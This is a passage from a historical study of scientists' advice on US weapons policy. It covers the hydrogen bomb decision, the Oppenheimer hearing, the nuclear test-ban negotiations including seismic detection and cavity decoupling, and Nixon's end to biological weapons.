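Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time". Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would undermine the policy of working for peace. Smyth wanted new negotiations on atomic energy, followed by an early review if they failed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow about controlling all weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or looked hopeless, they would go ahead with the bomb, provided the Defense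 Department agreed.

The military had been slow to ask for the hydrogen bomb, but on 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have it. They thought the military case decisively outweighed any moral objections. Two days later, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) recommended developing the bomb at the highest priority and warned that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

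By then the Super was no longer secret. A senator had mentioned it on television, and the Washington Post put the story on its front page on 18 November. Truman barred officials and advising scientists from discussing it in public. He asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Johnson, who favoured it; and Dean Acheson, now secretary of state.

Acheson had the deciding vote. He had worked with Oppenheimer on the 1946 plan for international control and listened to him again, but was not convinced. An associate recalled Acheson asking how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". After their conversation, Oppenheimer gave up his plan to appeal directly to Truman. George Kennan, Acheson's departing head of policy planning, opposed the bomb, but Kennan's successor, Paul Nitze, supported it.

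Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met only twice, on 22 December 1949 and 31 January 1950, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. Between the meetings, Truman read a longer paper by the Joint Chiefs and thought it "made a lot of sense". Smyth began to hint that he might support the bomb, and Pike was no longer sure of his own view. On 31 January Lilienthal reluctantly joined the other two in recommending that work should proceed, at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to say that any decision on production should wait, but he dropped this when Johnson objected. The three men took the recommendation to Truman, who approved it in seven minutes.

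Truman publicly told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He left the scale and pace of the effort to the commission and the Defense Department, as Foster later reminded Acheson in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. On the day of the announcement, Truman also ordered the re-examination of American aims and strategy that led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, so he approved work on the weapon before he had the review that might have clarified its purpose.

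The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. The news helps explain why he secretly ordered preparations for production on 10 March, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. It can't explain the January decision, since Galison and Bernstein found no contemporary evidence that Truman's three advisers knew about Fuchs in time.

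### Why the committee lost

Fear of a Soviet lead clearly influenced the decision, as it appears in nearly every argument for the bomb, and the Soviet atomic test of 1949 made it believable. The fear turned out to be exaggerated. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry in March 1954, and the Soviets didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955. But nobody in Washington could have known this in 1949, when American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about three years. The committee's majority had written that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would have a Super within a decade, and they had one in six years.

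The advocates also had better sponsors. McMahon could threaten Truman with trouble in Congress, and Strauss could argue from inside the commission. The GAC relied on Lilienthal, who was about to leave government. Oppenheimer privately doubted that Lilienthal still had the stamina even to persuade his fellow commissioners.

Galison and Bernstein nevertheless doubt that scientists on either side decided the result. They argue that Truman already leaned towards the bomb when he imposed secrecy in November, and that Acheson's beliefs about Soviet behaviour and military strength led him to favour it too. The decision is therefore a strong example of a leader choosing advice that fitted what he already wanted. The advocates had more influence earlier, in October, when they turned a neglected research project into a question the president had to answer. Although the committee had a standing channel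 for its advice throughout, the advocates determined when the question came up.

Some critics blamed the GAC for going beyond technical advice. Strauss told Truman that the commission was competent to judge whether the bomb was feasible and how it compared with atomic bombs, but that the Defense and State Departments should judge its military and diplomatic effects. This was a fair description of the division of labour, and in 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had said they had no special competence in politics. But the commission had asked the GAC about the bomb's military worth and likely use, and Strauss and the Berkeley scientists were just as willing as the GAC to predict Soviet behaviour.

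Purely technical advice would probably have hurt the committee's case against the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought the bomb would probably work within five years, which on technical grounds was a reason to start. It therefore needed its political argument, which Acheson rejected because he thought it was wrong about the Soviets. He doesn't seem to have cared whether physicists were entitled to make it.

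Secrecy hurt the committee more than the advocates, who only needed to persuade a few officials. In 1945 and 1946 scientists had beaten the War Department by appealing to the public and Congress. Truman's secrecy order prevented the committee's members from doing the same, while McMahon could still write to Truman. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that an open debate might have changed the result.

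The polls partly support him. Americans backed Truman's decision by 73 per cent to 18, but they were at first almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets before going ahead. By March, after weeks of public argument, 68 per cent wanted to try that first. But more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail, so open debate might only have delayed the programme. Some opponents of the bomb hadn't wanted publicity either. Szilard thought the public wasn't ready for the question, and Bethe worried that a public row would push the Soviets into a race.

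### How the scientists' views had shifted since 1942

Of the main participants in the hydrogen bomb debate, only Teller was consistent. Galison and Bernstein argue that the picture of two fixed camps, one led by Oppenheimer and the other by Teller, comes from relying too much on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing.

During the war nobody at Los Alamos objected to a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. In 1942 some physicists thought the atomic bomb would be so simple that they could concentrate on the Super. In a June 1945 report, the four physicists of the Scientific Panel recommended giving the Super as high a priority as wartime work allowed. Strauss quoted that report to Truman in 1949 because Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had helped write it, were now advising the opposite.

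After Hiroshima the same four men turned against the hydrogen bomb. Compton wrote in September 1945 that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. Then the talks on international control failed, and early in 1947 Fermi urged the GAC to support research on the Super. Oppenheimer and Conant agreed uneasily, and by 1948 Compton wanted the United States to have the hydrogen bomb first. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, while Fermi, Oppenheimer and Conant turned against it again.

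Most of the opponents later changed their minds again. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult on the project, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. For a while it seemed he might be right, because calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better method, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet". Bethe now believed that the United States was in a race it had to win, and he joined the work.

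These changes followed events such as Hiroshima, the failed talks and the Soviet test more closely than they followed new arguments. They also make it harder to say that Truman rejected the settled view of the country's best physicists, because although all eight committee members agreed in October 1949, several had held the opposite view a few weeks before.

### York's estimate of what restraint would have cost

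York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway. He assumed that the United States would have carried out the rest of the committee's advice, including better fission weapons and the booster. It would then have had a very large fission bomb by November 1952, the month it did test one with a yield of 500 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

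In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably smaller than the big American bomb. York compares what happened with two alternatives. He argues that the Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme, which would have had wide support, better computers and results from the booster tests.

| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
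|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a better design existed and may have given them clues through its fallout. Even in his worst case, the two countries would have tested within months of each other. The United States had more production capacity and a large stock of atomic bombs, so he concluded that the balance wouldn't have changed. Holding back would also have created a chance of an agreement to stop both programmes. He put that chance well below even, but thought it worth some risk.

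York's timetable depends on Americans finding the crucial idea on schedule. Bethe wrote in 1952 that Teller and Ulam's discovery came from "a series of accidents" and that nobody could have predicted when it would happen. If so, a programme begun in 1953 might have taken much longer than York allowed. The same uncertainty applies to the Soviet programme, so it widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

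Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet bomb, raised a different objection in his memoirs. He believed that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Strauss had similarly told Truman in 1949 that the Kremlin wouldn't believe a promise to hold back. Sakharov's account makes an early agreement seem much less likely, but it doesn't affect York's claim about safety, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. York also hoped for an agreement after Stalin, between Eisenhower and Khrushchev.

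York's estimate seems sound on the military balance over a few years. It is weaker on politics, since the Joint Chiefs had called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" partly because of how allies and the American public would react to one, even if it lasted only a few months.

In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush made a more limited proposal, to postpone the first full test and seek a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, because neither country could develop the weapon without tests. This required less trust than the 1949 plan had, but it found no support in Washington. By then the test was months away, and most of the government wanted the bomb.

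### The case against Oppenheimer

The advocates had won in 1950, but many of them thought Oppenheimer was still obstructing the programme. A panel he chaired had called the hydrogen bomb a long-range project and urged more work on fission weapons. He had also annoyed the Air Force with the Vista study, which favoured tactical weapons over big bombers.

In 1952 Latimer, the chemist Harold Urey and others wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the GAC. The chemist Kenneth Pitzer told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller told the FBI that Oppenheimer was not disloyal, but that he hoped to see him lose all his advisory posts. He also asked the bureau to hold back some of his other remarks about Oppenheimer. That summer Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out.

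Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953. The Soviet test in August convinced him that he had been right, and he soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November Borden accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had delivered Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, was now the commission's general manager. In December he sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, and his conflicting accounts of a wartime approach about passing information to the Soviets. In the last, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

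The evidence that Oppenheimer had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb was mixed. Recruiters at Los Alamos had complained that he stayed neutral when his encouragement would have helped them. But he had advised the physicist John Wheeler on setting up a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, and Teller himself reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the new design in 1951. Teller told the hearing that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years sooner. Bethe thought that only technical ignorance had caused an essential delay after 1950.

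A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". But five people who had favoured the bomb in 1949 testified for Oppenheimer, including Dean and the mathematician John von Neumann.

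The board voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but thought his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about using him again. In late June the commission voted four to one against him, with Smyth dissenting. Its majority cited his past associations and defects in his character, and denied holding his 1949 opinions against him.

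That denial is hard to accept in full. Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers during the war, which would have been a problem for anyone with a clearance. But the government had known most of his history for years and kept using him. The case moved forward when people who had fought him over the hydrogen bomb gained the power to reopen it.

Other advisers could see that they might lose their access if they dissented, and Oppenheimer wasn't the only one who suffered for it. Conant lost the 1950 election for president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Latimer later told the FBI that he had helped defeat him. But some dissenters kept their influence. Rabi had called the weapon evil, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the GAC, and Bethe took part in the Geneva test-ban talks a few years later. Unlike Oppenheimer, neither man had a past that opponents could easily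 turn into a security case.

Because of the hearing, Teller also lost the respect of much of his profession, but he kept his influence in Washington and soon used it, as Strauss did, to oppose a test ban. Oppenheimer, who died in 1967, never advised the government on secret matters again. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the 1954 decision on the grounds that the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

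## The nuclear test ban, 1954 to 1963

After pushing Oppenheimer out of government in 1954, Lewis Strauss controlled most of what President Eisenhower heard from scientists about nuclear tests. By early 1958 a rival group had largely taken his place, and that August Eisenhower agreed to stop testing. Because Eisenhower was president throughout, the test ban shows more clearly than most cases what a change of advisers can do.

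### Strauss and the "clean" bomb

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was nearly twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss chaired, denied that such tests harmed health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

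Eisenhower already liked the idea of stopping nuclear tests. In May 1954 he complained to the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. But Strauss and senior Pentagon officials believed the United States needed tests to stay ahead, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the commission.

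Eisenhower also relied on Strauss personally. Strauss (1957) recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that on 9 August 1957 Eisenhower didn't want to decide about a coming test series or the disarmament talks without hearing Strauss's view, and sent for him that afternoon.

The most striking use of this access came on 24 June 1957, when Strauss met Eisenhower with three physicists from the University of California: Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills. American negotiators in London were then pressing for a temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests. According to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, the physicists said that the United States now knew how to make a "clean" superbomb with 95 per cent less fallout. Most of the dangerous fallout from a hydrogen bomb comes from fission, so a bomb that got nearly all its energy from fusion would spread much less of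 it. Perfecting such a bomb would take more tests, so public fear of fallout, the best argument for a ban, had also become a reason to keep testing. Rigden, who misdates the meeting to 1955, reports that Teller described a halt to testing as "a crime against humanity".

Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was not convinced. He wrote to urge Eisenhower not to reverse his position on a ban, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. But Dulles was not a physicist, and Eisenhower had no science adviser of his own who could tell him what the three visitors had left out.

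### Sputnik and Killian's committee

The month Sputnik was launched, Eisenhower met with scientists from the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman had created in 1951 and never consulted. Its chairman was Rabi, who had become Eisenhower's friend when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Sputnik could easily have strengthened Strauss's side instead. More weapons were an obvious response, and Teller said on television that the United States had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor.

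Earlier in 1957 Rabi had gone to the White House to complain about cuts in research, but received only sympathy. On 15 October, eleven days after the Sputnik launch, he returned with his committee. He told Eisenhower that many presidential decisions had a strong scientific component and that the president needed a science adviser. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both proposals and appointed Killian as adviser on 7 November. By 1 December Rabi's committee had become PSAC, with direct access to the president. Rabi and Eisenhower had already been friends for years, so Sputnik is the best explanation for the different response.

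The scientists' new position soon helped revive an idea that had failed without them. In January 1958 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed a network of instrument posts to detect nuclear tests. According to McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), Strauss and Dulles both dismissed it, and Stassen resigned the next month. Within weeks a scientific panel had recommended a similar network, and this time the government took it seriously. McDonnell thinks Stassen's departure also helped, because officials such as Dulles hadn't wanted to associate themselves with his views.

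### What the Bethe panel told Eisenhower

Killian chose Hans Bethe to chair that panel. Its other members came from PSAC, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, so opponents of a ban were represented. The *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* (Office of the Historian, 27 March 1958) concluded that a monitoring system could detect every kind of Soviet test except some small underground ones. The system would need about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, inspectors who could go immediately to any suspicious site, and occasional flights overhead.

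The panel also judged that by the end of 1958 the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight of warhead. If testing went on indefinitely, both countries would approach the same physical limits, and the Soviets would probably improve faster because they had further to go. But a halt would delay light warheads for submarine missiles and missile defence, and the weapons laboratories would decline. As for clean bombs, the panel pointed out that an ordinary bomb also produces much less fallout if it explodes high enough to keep its fireball off the ground, though some targets, such as runways, would still require a ground burst.

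The panel could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a later State Department overview, describes the panel as supporting a suspension, but PSAC made that recommendation, with one member dissenting. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that a ban would lock in the American lead. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, disagreed with them more about how much risk to accept than about the weapons. He accepted that more testing would probably narrow the lead, but still thought a halt would hurt the United States unless it came with wider disarmament and a working control system.

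### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air by its radioactive debris, sound waves and radio pulse. They can detect a deep underground explosion only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

In 1958, seismologists told explosions from earthquakes mainly by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear pull therefore marks an event as an earthquake. Records that show only pushes are much weaker evidence of an explosion, because the stations may all lie in directions where an earthquake pushes, or background noise may have hidden a weak pull. Fisk explained in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy,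 March 21* (1961) that seismic stations could identify some earthquakes but could not identify an underground explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the site of any event that the stations could not identify.

James Fisk, of Bell Laboratories, had led the Western delegation at the Geneva Conference of Experts, where Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in July and August 1958 to design a monitoring system. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, described the bargaining in an article for the agency. At first the conference tried to cover explosions as small as one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from each event, which would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100. When the West suggested designing for five kilotons instead, its estimate fell to 160 to 170 stations, and the Soviet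 estimate rose to 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended.

The final plan had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. It would identify at least 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that this would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of this size a year. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a system they could cheat, but the Soviets had pressed for a more sensitive one. Scoville concluded that the Soviets would sooner break a ban openly than risk getting caught cheating.

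Eisenhower made his decision on 18 August, while the experts were finishing their report. Quarles warned of a military disadvantage, and Killian replied that a pause would favour the country with the lead. Strauss had left the commission by then. His successor, John McCone, didn't want to confront the president, so he asked Strauss to do it. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower replied that the commission's approach could only lead to an endless arms race. On 22 August he announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and all three countries stopped testing after two more Soviet tests in early November.

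### How the estimate changed

Much of the American evidence on underground explosions came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. Hardtack II, a test series in autumn 1958, provided more data, and the results were bad for PSAC. They suggested that a bomb of a given size resembled a weaker earthquake than the experts had assumed, and weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The experts had expected to identify 80 to 90 per cent of explosions of five kilotons or more, but the new data raised that threshold to 20 kilotons.

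PSAC itself announced the new findings on 5 January 1959. Dulles thought the Soviets would see the reversal as "a breach of faith", and they refused to discuss the findings. The Soviets turned out to be partly right. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The office's work was so secret that a review did not find the error until several years later.

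Albert Latter's argument about cavities did more lasting damage. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and melts the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads its pressure over the whole wall. If the pressure stays low enough, the rock springs back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling.

A PSAC panel that included both Bethe and Latter studied the idea in March 1959. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported the panel's conclusion that a suitable chamber could weaken the signal by a factor of ten or more, and in theory by far more. The signals from two Hardtack II explosions of about the same size had already differed by a factor of ten, although nobody had tried to hide either one. The panel asked for experiments because its members didn't know how much pressure real rock could take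 or how common cracks were in it.

The experiments, called Cowboy, used up to 2,000 pounds of conventional explosive in two salt caverns. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, took them as proof of the principle. He still estimated that a big enough cavity in salt would make the signal 300 times weaker than that of an ordinary explosion in Nevada's volcanic tuff. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* explains that this factor came from comparing a calculated explosion in salt with the measured signal from the Rainier explosion.

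Cowboy also showed that the method still worked, though less effectively, when the cavity was too small. Latter and others had thought it might fail completely. One charge produced 15 times the safe pressure, yet its signal was still about 75 times weaker than in tuff.

A country that wants to hide a 20-kiloton test in salt about a kilometre down needs, by Latter's rule of 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, a cavity of 1.4 million cubic metres, or a sphere about 140 metres across. The signal then looks like that of an ordinary explosion of about 0.07 kilotons (20 ÷ 300). With a cavity one fifteenth as large, it looks like that of about 0.27 kilotons (20 ÷ 75).

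| A 20-kiloton explosion | Size of cavity | Apparent size of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| In Nevada tuff, without a cavity | None | 20 kilotons |
| In a full-sized salt cavity | 1.4 million cubic metres, about 140 metres across | 0.07 kilotons |
| In a salt cavity one fifteenth of that size | 93,000 cubic metres, about 56 metres across | 0.27 kilotons |

Fisk's panel estimated in 1961 that the complete Geneva system, where its coverage was worst, would have an even chance of locating an explosion of between 0.6 and 1.8 kilotons. Both hidden explosions fall below that range, and Latter wrote that cavities of the smaller size already existed. He was extrapolating from small chemical explosions to nuclear ones, but he thought the differences would, if anything, make cheating easier.

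Hiding a large bomb would still be slow and expensive. Fisk's panel estimated that using cavities would multiply the cost of a 50-kiloton programme by three to five and delay it by two to five years, with the added risk that spies would notice the digging. The panel also found that moving most of the 21 planned Soviet stations into earthquake zones could cut the number of unexplained Soviet events above the five-kiloton level from between 130 and 180 a year to between 46 and 60. All these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two or more. In 2012, the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* still described data on nuclear explosions in cavities as very sparse.

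### The end of the moratorium

How much these changes mattered depended on how reliable a ban had to be. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, said in March 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence" against cheating. This surprised McCone. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an airtight system. Eisenhower kept pressing for an agreement but never overruled or dismissed the officials who wanted stricter safeguards.

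Meanwhile the negotiators bargained over the number of inspections. American officials considered 100 a year in 1959, asked for 20 in the early 1960s, and later came down to eight to ten. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later hinted at two or three. The bargaining was about more than seismology. Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into a closed country, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness.

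In spring 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which both would suspend temporarily. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled the details collapsed.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union openly resumed testing. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

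The moratorium ended with open Soviet tests, after officials in Washington had spent more than two years arguing about whether tests could be hidden in underground cavities. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviets would end a ban this way. Fisk's panel had found no evidence of secret Soviet tests, although it couldn't rule them out. But Strauss's allies could reply that the Soviets had chosen the moment, and that a ban either side could drop at will gave little protection.

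### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy mainly wanted a ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for an agreement, but they still couldn't agree on the number of inspections. In summer 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could monitor such a ban largely from outside the other's territory, so the treaty required no inspectors.

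The hawkish advisers had proposed something similar years before. In September 1958 Teller had suggested exempting underground tests that the system couldn't detect. In January 1959 McCone had wanted to ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until the inspection problem was solved. Dulles blocked that plan, but in April Eisenhower offered Moscow a version of it, and the Soviets refused.

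In August 1963 Teller nevertheless urged the Senate to reject the treaty. He testified that it would endanger the country, mainly because it would stop the atmospheric tests that missile defence required. Fisk's panel had judged in 1961 that the critical problems in missile defence, such as telling real warheads from decoys, lay outside the physics of nuclear explosions. But Teller's worry had some basis, because the panel had also wanted to know more about how high-altitude explosions blind radar, and it had written before the latest Soviet tests.

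The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried the White House more than Teller did, because their opposition would have doomed the treaty. In April they had insisted on tests "in all environments". They later agreed to support the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous underground testing programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

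The American, Soviet and British governments stopped testing in the atmosphere. This was a gain for public health. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But underground testing became routine, and both superpowers went on developing new weapons. PSAC's scientists had wanted a ban on all tests, but they got only the part that the weapons laboratories could most easily accept.

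### Two explanations of Eisenhower's change of course

Macdonald, in *Eisenhower's Scientists*, and the historian Benjamin Greene, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, agree that advisers mattered, but they give Eisenhower different roles. Macdonald argues that the main struggle was between groups of scientists, and that Strauss's group controlled the official channels until Sputnik gave rival scientists a chance to discredit the group and take over. Greene argues that Eisenhower strongly wanted a ban, and that Strauss and Teller held him back, sometimes by manipulating him.

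Greene's account fits the early evidence better. Eisenhower was interested in a moratorium in 1954, more than three years before PSAC existed, so its members can't have given him the idea. But his preference alone doesn't explain why he waited until 1958, or why he began promising clean bombs two days after three physicists told him about them. Macdonald's account explains the timing. Together, the two accounts suggest that PSAC influenced Eisenhower by giving him credible technical reasons to do what he already wanted, after years of advisers giving him reasons not to.

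Eisenhower faced other pressures to halt testing in 1958. Fallout had become a political problem at home and abroad. The Soviets announced their own halt on 31 March, four days after the Bethe panel reported. Dulles, who had dismissed Stassen's plan in January, was asking by late April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He became a powerful sponsor for PSAC, for reasons that had little to do with seismology. Eisenhower might have stopped testing without PSAC, but it would have been much harder while Strauss was still his main source of scientific advice.

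Neither explanation accounts as well for the failure to get a full ban. From 1958 to 1961 the president listened to PSAC and agreed with it, but PSAC couldn't secure Soviet consent or the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

### The price of a technical case

Paul Rubinson's thesis, *Containing science*, suggests that the scientists' success was also limited because the government could counter their technical arguments with other scientists' objections or adopt the arguments for its own ends. In the test-ban debate, Bethe and his colleagues could therefore win only by accepting nuclear deterrence. Their best argument was that a ban would preserve American superiority. After Bethe reassured Herter in November 1958 that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield", it was hard for him to argue that having them was wrong.

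New data could also undermine a technical case. PSAC had told Eisenhower that monitoring would work, so the Hardtack II results and Latter's cavity theory counted against its advice. Other scientists opposed testing because fallout killed people. Their argument didn't depend on how small an underground explosion could be detected, but it gave the public little reason to object once the tests moved underground.

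Rubinson is right about the scientists' vulnerability, but "consistent defeat" is too strong for a campaign that helped end American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. It is also unclear whether a moral case would have done better, since the General Advisory Committee had made one against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost. In 1961 Fisk's panel, which included Bethe, tried to limit the damage by warning that positions on this question should not be "controlled by the technical issues". By then opponents of a ban had spent two years treating every new way to hide a test as a reason not to sign.

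## Biological weapons and missile defence under Nixon, 1969 to 1973

In March 1969 President Nixon decided to build a missile defence despite opposition from several former presidential science advisers. That November he followed the recommendation of a President's Science Advisory Committee panel and gave up biological weapons. His science adviser during both decisions was Lee DuBridge, who in 1949 had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb in the report of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee.

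### The review of biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing weapons that spread anthrax and other diseases. Few Americans knew much about them, but many worried about chemical weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had already helped write a letter asking President Johnson to review American policy on both kinds of weapon. About 5,000 scientists signed it, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018).

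On 30 April 1969, Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes. Laird said he was increasingly concerned about the programmes and about "our public posture". Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), which asked officials to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use in war. The science adviser was one of the five officials who received the order.

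The Pentagon missed the first deadline, but Laird kept pushing. In a handwritten note to an aide, he wrote, "I requested this study and I'm most interested in it" (State Department, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). He wanted to limit biological work to defence and to guarding against technological surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep an offensive capability, but State Department staff advised the secretary of state to support Laird.

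PSAC's panel had finished its own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that DuBridge passed this on to Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed. He also wanted wide publicity for the decision, because he thought years of inconsistent policy had left the public cynical. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records that DuBridge's office was represented a week later, when Kissinger chaired the main discussion of the options.

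Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would limit its research to defence. He also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

### Meselson's access to Kissinger

Meselson had no official part in the review. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he said the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him for the summer of 1963 to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about that subject, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. At Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, a colonel showed him a seven-storey building for making anthrax and told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

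Meselson thought the best reason not to develop biological weapons was that they could kill as many people as nuclear weapons for much less money. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, which suited the United States, and a cheaper alternative would mostly help other countries. As with Bethe's case for a test ban, hawkish officials could accept this argument for restraint because it aimed to preserve an American advantage.

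Meselson had met Kissinger at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building and attended the same arms control seminar. After Nixon appointed Kissinger, they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Kissinger also told Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on his staff, to get to know Meselson.

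It isn't clear how close Meselson and Kissinger were. The day after Nixon's announcement, Meselson (1969) apologised to Kissinger because the New York Times had called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. He wrote that he would be glad if it were true, but he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. Meselson (2010) told the historian Niall Ferguson that he had been involved "on the periphery as a friend and informal consultant".

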